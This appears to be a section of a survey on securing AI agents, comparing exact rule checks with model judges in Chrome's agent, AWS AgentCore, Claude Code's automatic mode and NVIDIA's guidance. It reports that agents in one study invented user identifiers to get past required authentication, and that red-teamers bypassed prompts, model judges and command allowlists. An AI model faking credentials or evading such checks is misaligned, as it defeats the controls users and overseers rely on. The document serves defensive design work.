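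*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) measured how agents cope with blocks. It is the source of the survey finding that blocking up to 94% of forbidden actions left few tasks completed safely. The study tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated airline and retail tasks. After a block, the agents recovered in at most 21% of cases, and almost never in the more complex retail tasks. Many of the successful tasks were unsafe because the models had invented user identifiers to get past the required authentication.

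In the airline results in *Reason Less, Verify More*, by contrast, blocking forbidden changes raised the number of completed tasks. The two studies used different models and checks, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the difference in results. In both studies, the benefit of a correct block depended on whether the agent still had a permitted way to finish the task and could find it.

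### Designs in use

Google's Chrome browser combines the most kinds of check. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes an agent that clicks and types on websites for the user. Its planning model reads web pages, so a page can mislead it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. A classifier also scans pages for injected instructions.

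Some of Chrome's checks are exact. The agent can open an address that the model has written only if the address is known to be public, which prevents the model from hiding private data in it. The agent must also ask the user before visiting any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks.

Chrome also limits the agent to a set of sites related to the task. The browser can enforce this set exactly, but a version of the critic decides whether to add a new site. Because this judge can widen the agent's permissions, the boundary is only as reliable as the critic. Keeping web content away from the critic makes it harder to mislead but gives it less information. Google Cloud later wrote that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but no model can guarantee that. Parker gives no error rate for the critic.

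*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, an independent study from the University of Washington, tests how well such browsers keep sites apart. It reports stealing data across sites through OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers also found the conditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, provided that a prompt injection succeeds first, but they didn't demonstrate the full attack on those three.

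Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies mainly on exact checks in its AgentCore Gateway, which sits between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* announced policy checks for the gateway in March 2026. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway blocks every call that no Cedar policy permits. It also hides tools that the policies would always refuse, so that the model does not try to call them.

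A language model can draft the Cedar policies from an administrator's description, and a solver then checks them for mistakes. In one example, an administrator adds a condition to an exception for limited-edition products. This shrinks the exception, so the new policy would allow a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old policy refused, even though the change looks stricter. The solver reports that the new policy permits more, but it can't determine whether the administrator wanted that.

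The gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. AWS has added rules that depend on a session's history, such as spending caps and required sequences of steps. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a request may also pass through the customer's own infrastructure. The customer then has to add code that forwards the session's token, or the gateway can't connect later steps with earlier ones.

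Claude Code relies more on judgment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the automatic judge as a middle way between asking the user about every step and having no checks. The judge makes decisions that a person would otherwise make, and both can make mistakes.

NVIDIA's security testers spent six months attacking agents and concluded that exact controls should come first. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends restricting who can use an agent, isolating any code it runs, blocking network connections that aren't on an approved list, and keeping passwords out of its reach. The testers repeatedly got past prompts and model judges. They also found that lists of allowed commands gave limited protection. Such a list checks a command's name exactly, but a permitted command that runs tests or installs software can run almost any program.

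| Design | Exact parts | Judged parts | Can a judge widen what the agent may do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Known public addresses, list of sensitive sites, enforcement of the site set | Veto on actions, choice of sites, scan for injections | Yes, by adding sites |
| AWS AgentCore | Cedar policies at the gateway, analysis of the policies | Drafting of policies, if a model does it | Only while someone is writing the policies |
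| Claude Code's automatic mode | Fixed rules that allow harmless actions | Decisions on the remaining actions | Yes, by approving what a user would otherwise decide |
| NVIDIA's recommendations | User access, isolation, network list, storage of passwords | None of the four main controls | No |

The makers' descriptions don't establish which design is safest, because the products do different work. A company can list a refund agent's tools in advance, which suits Cedar. Nobody can list every website a browsing agent will need, so Chrome has to judge relevance as the task proceeds.

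### Feasibility by property

Any exact check requires someone to write rules. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' plans against formal rules, reports that translating the policy documents of three benchmarks took a few hours each, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the software-generated rules. A company's policies may be longer and less consistent, and somebody has to update the rules whenever the tools change.

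| Property | Exact check | What it misses | Cost | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission narrowing | Yes, for lists and for languages such as Cedar | An original scope that is too broad | One lookup per permission, or about 75 ms for a Cedar comparison | Check each call against the scope of every earlier agent in the chain |
| Calls within scope | Yes, by lookup in a list | Harmful use of permitted calls | About 0.5 ms per call, and upkeep of the list | Smaller permissions and spending caps |
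| Order and totals | Yes, if a violation is visible before it happens | Duties to act eventually, and harmful sequences nobody foresaw | Memory that all the agents' monitors share | Allow an irreversible step only after the other required steps are complete |
| Output schema | Yes | False or biased values in the right format | Little computing time, but worse results on tasks that need free text | Compare values with trusted records |
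| Data origin | Yes, if the labels are correct | Wrong labels, and flows that the system doesn't track | Up to about three times the tokens in CaMeL's main test, and fewer completed tasks | Endorsement by a person, or answers limited to a few safe values |
| Containment after a violation | Yes, by revoking permissions | Violations nobody detects, and effects that have already occurred | One approval from the central service per high-risk call | Undo what is reversible and tell the user what is not |
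| Intent preservation | Only for the parts that someone has written as rules | Everything the rules leave out | Hours of writing per policy, plus model calls and false rejections for a judge | A judge that can only block, and a person for irreversible actions |
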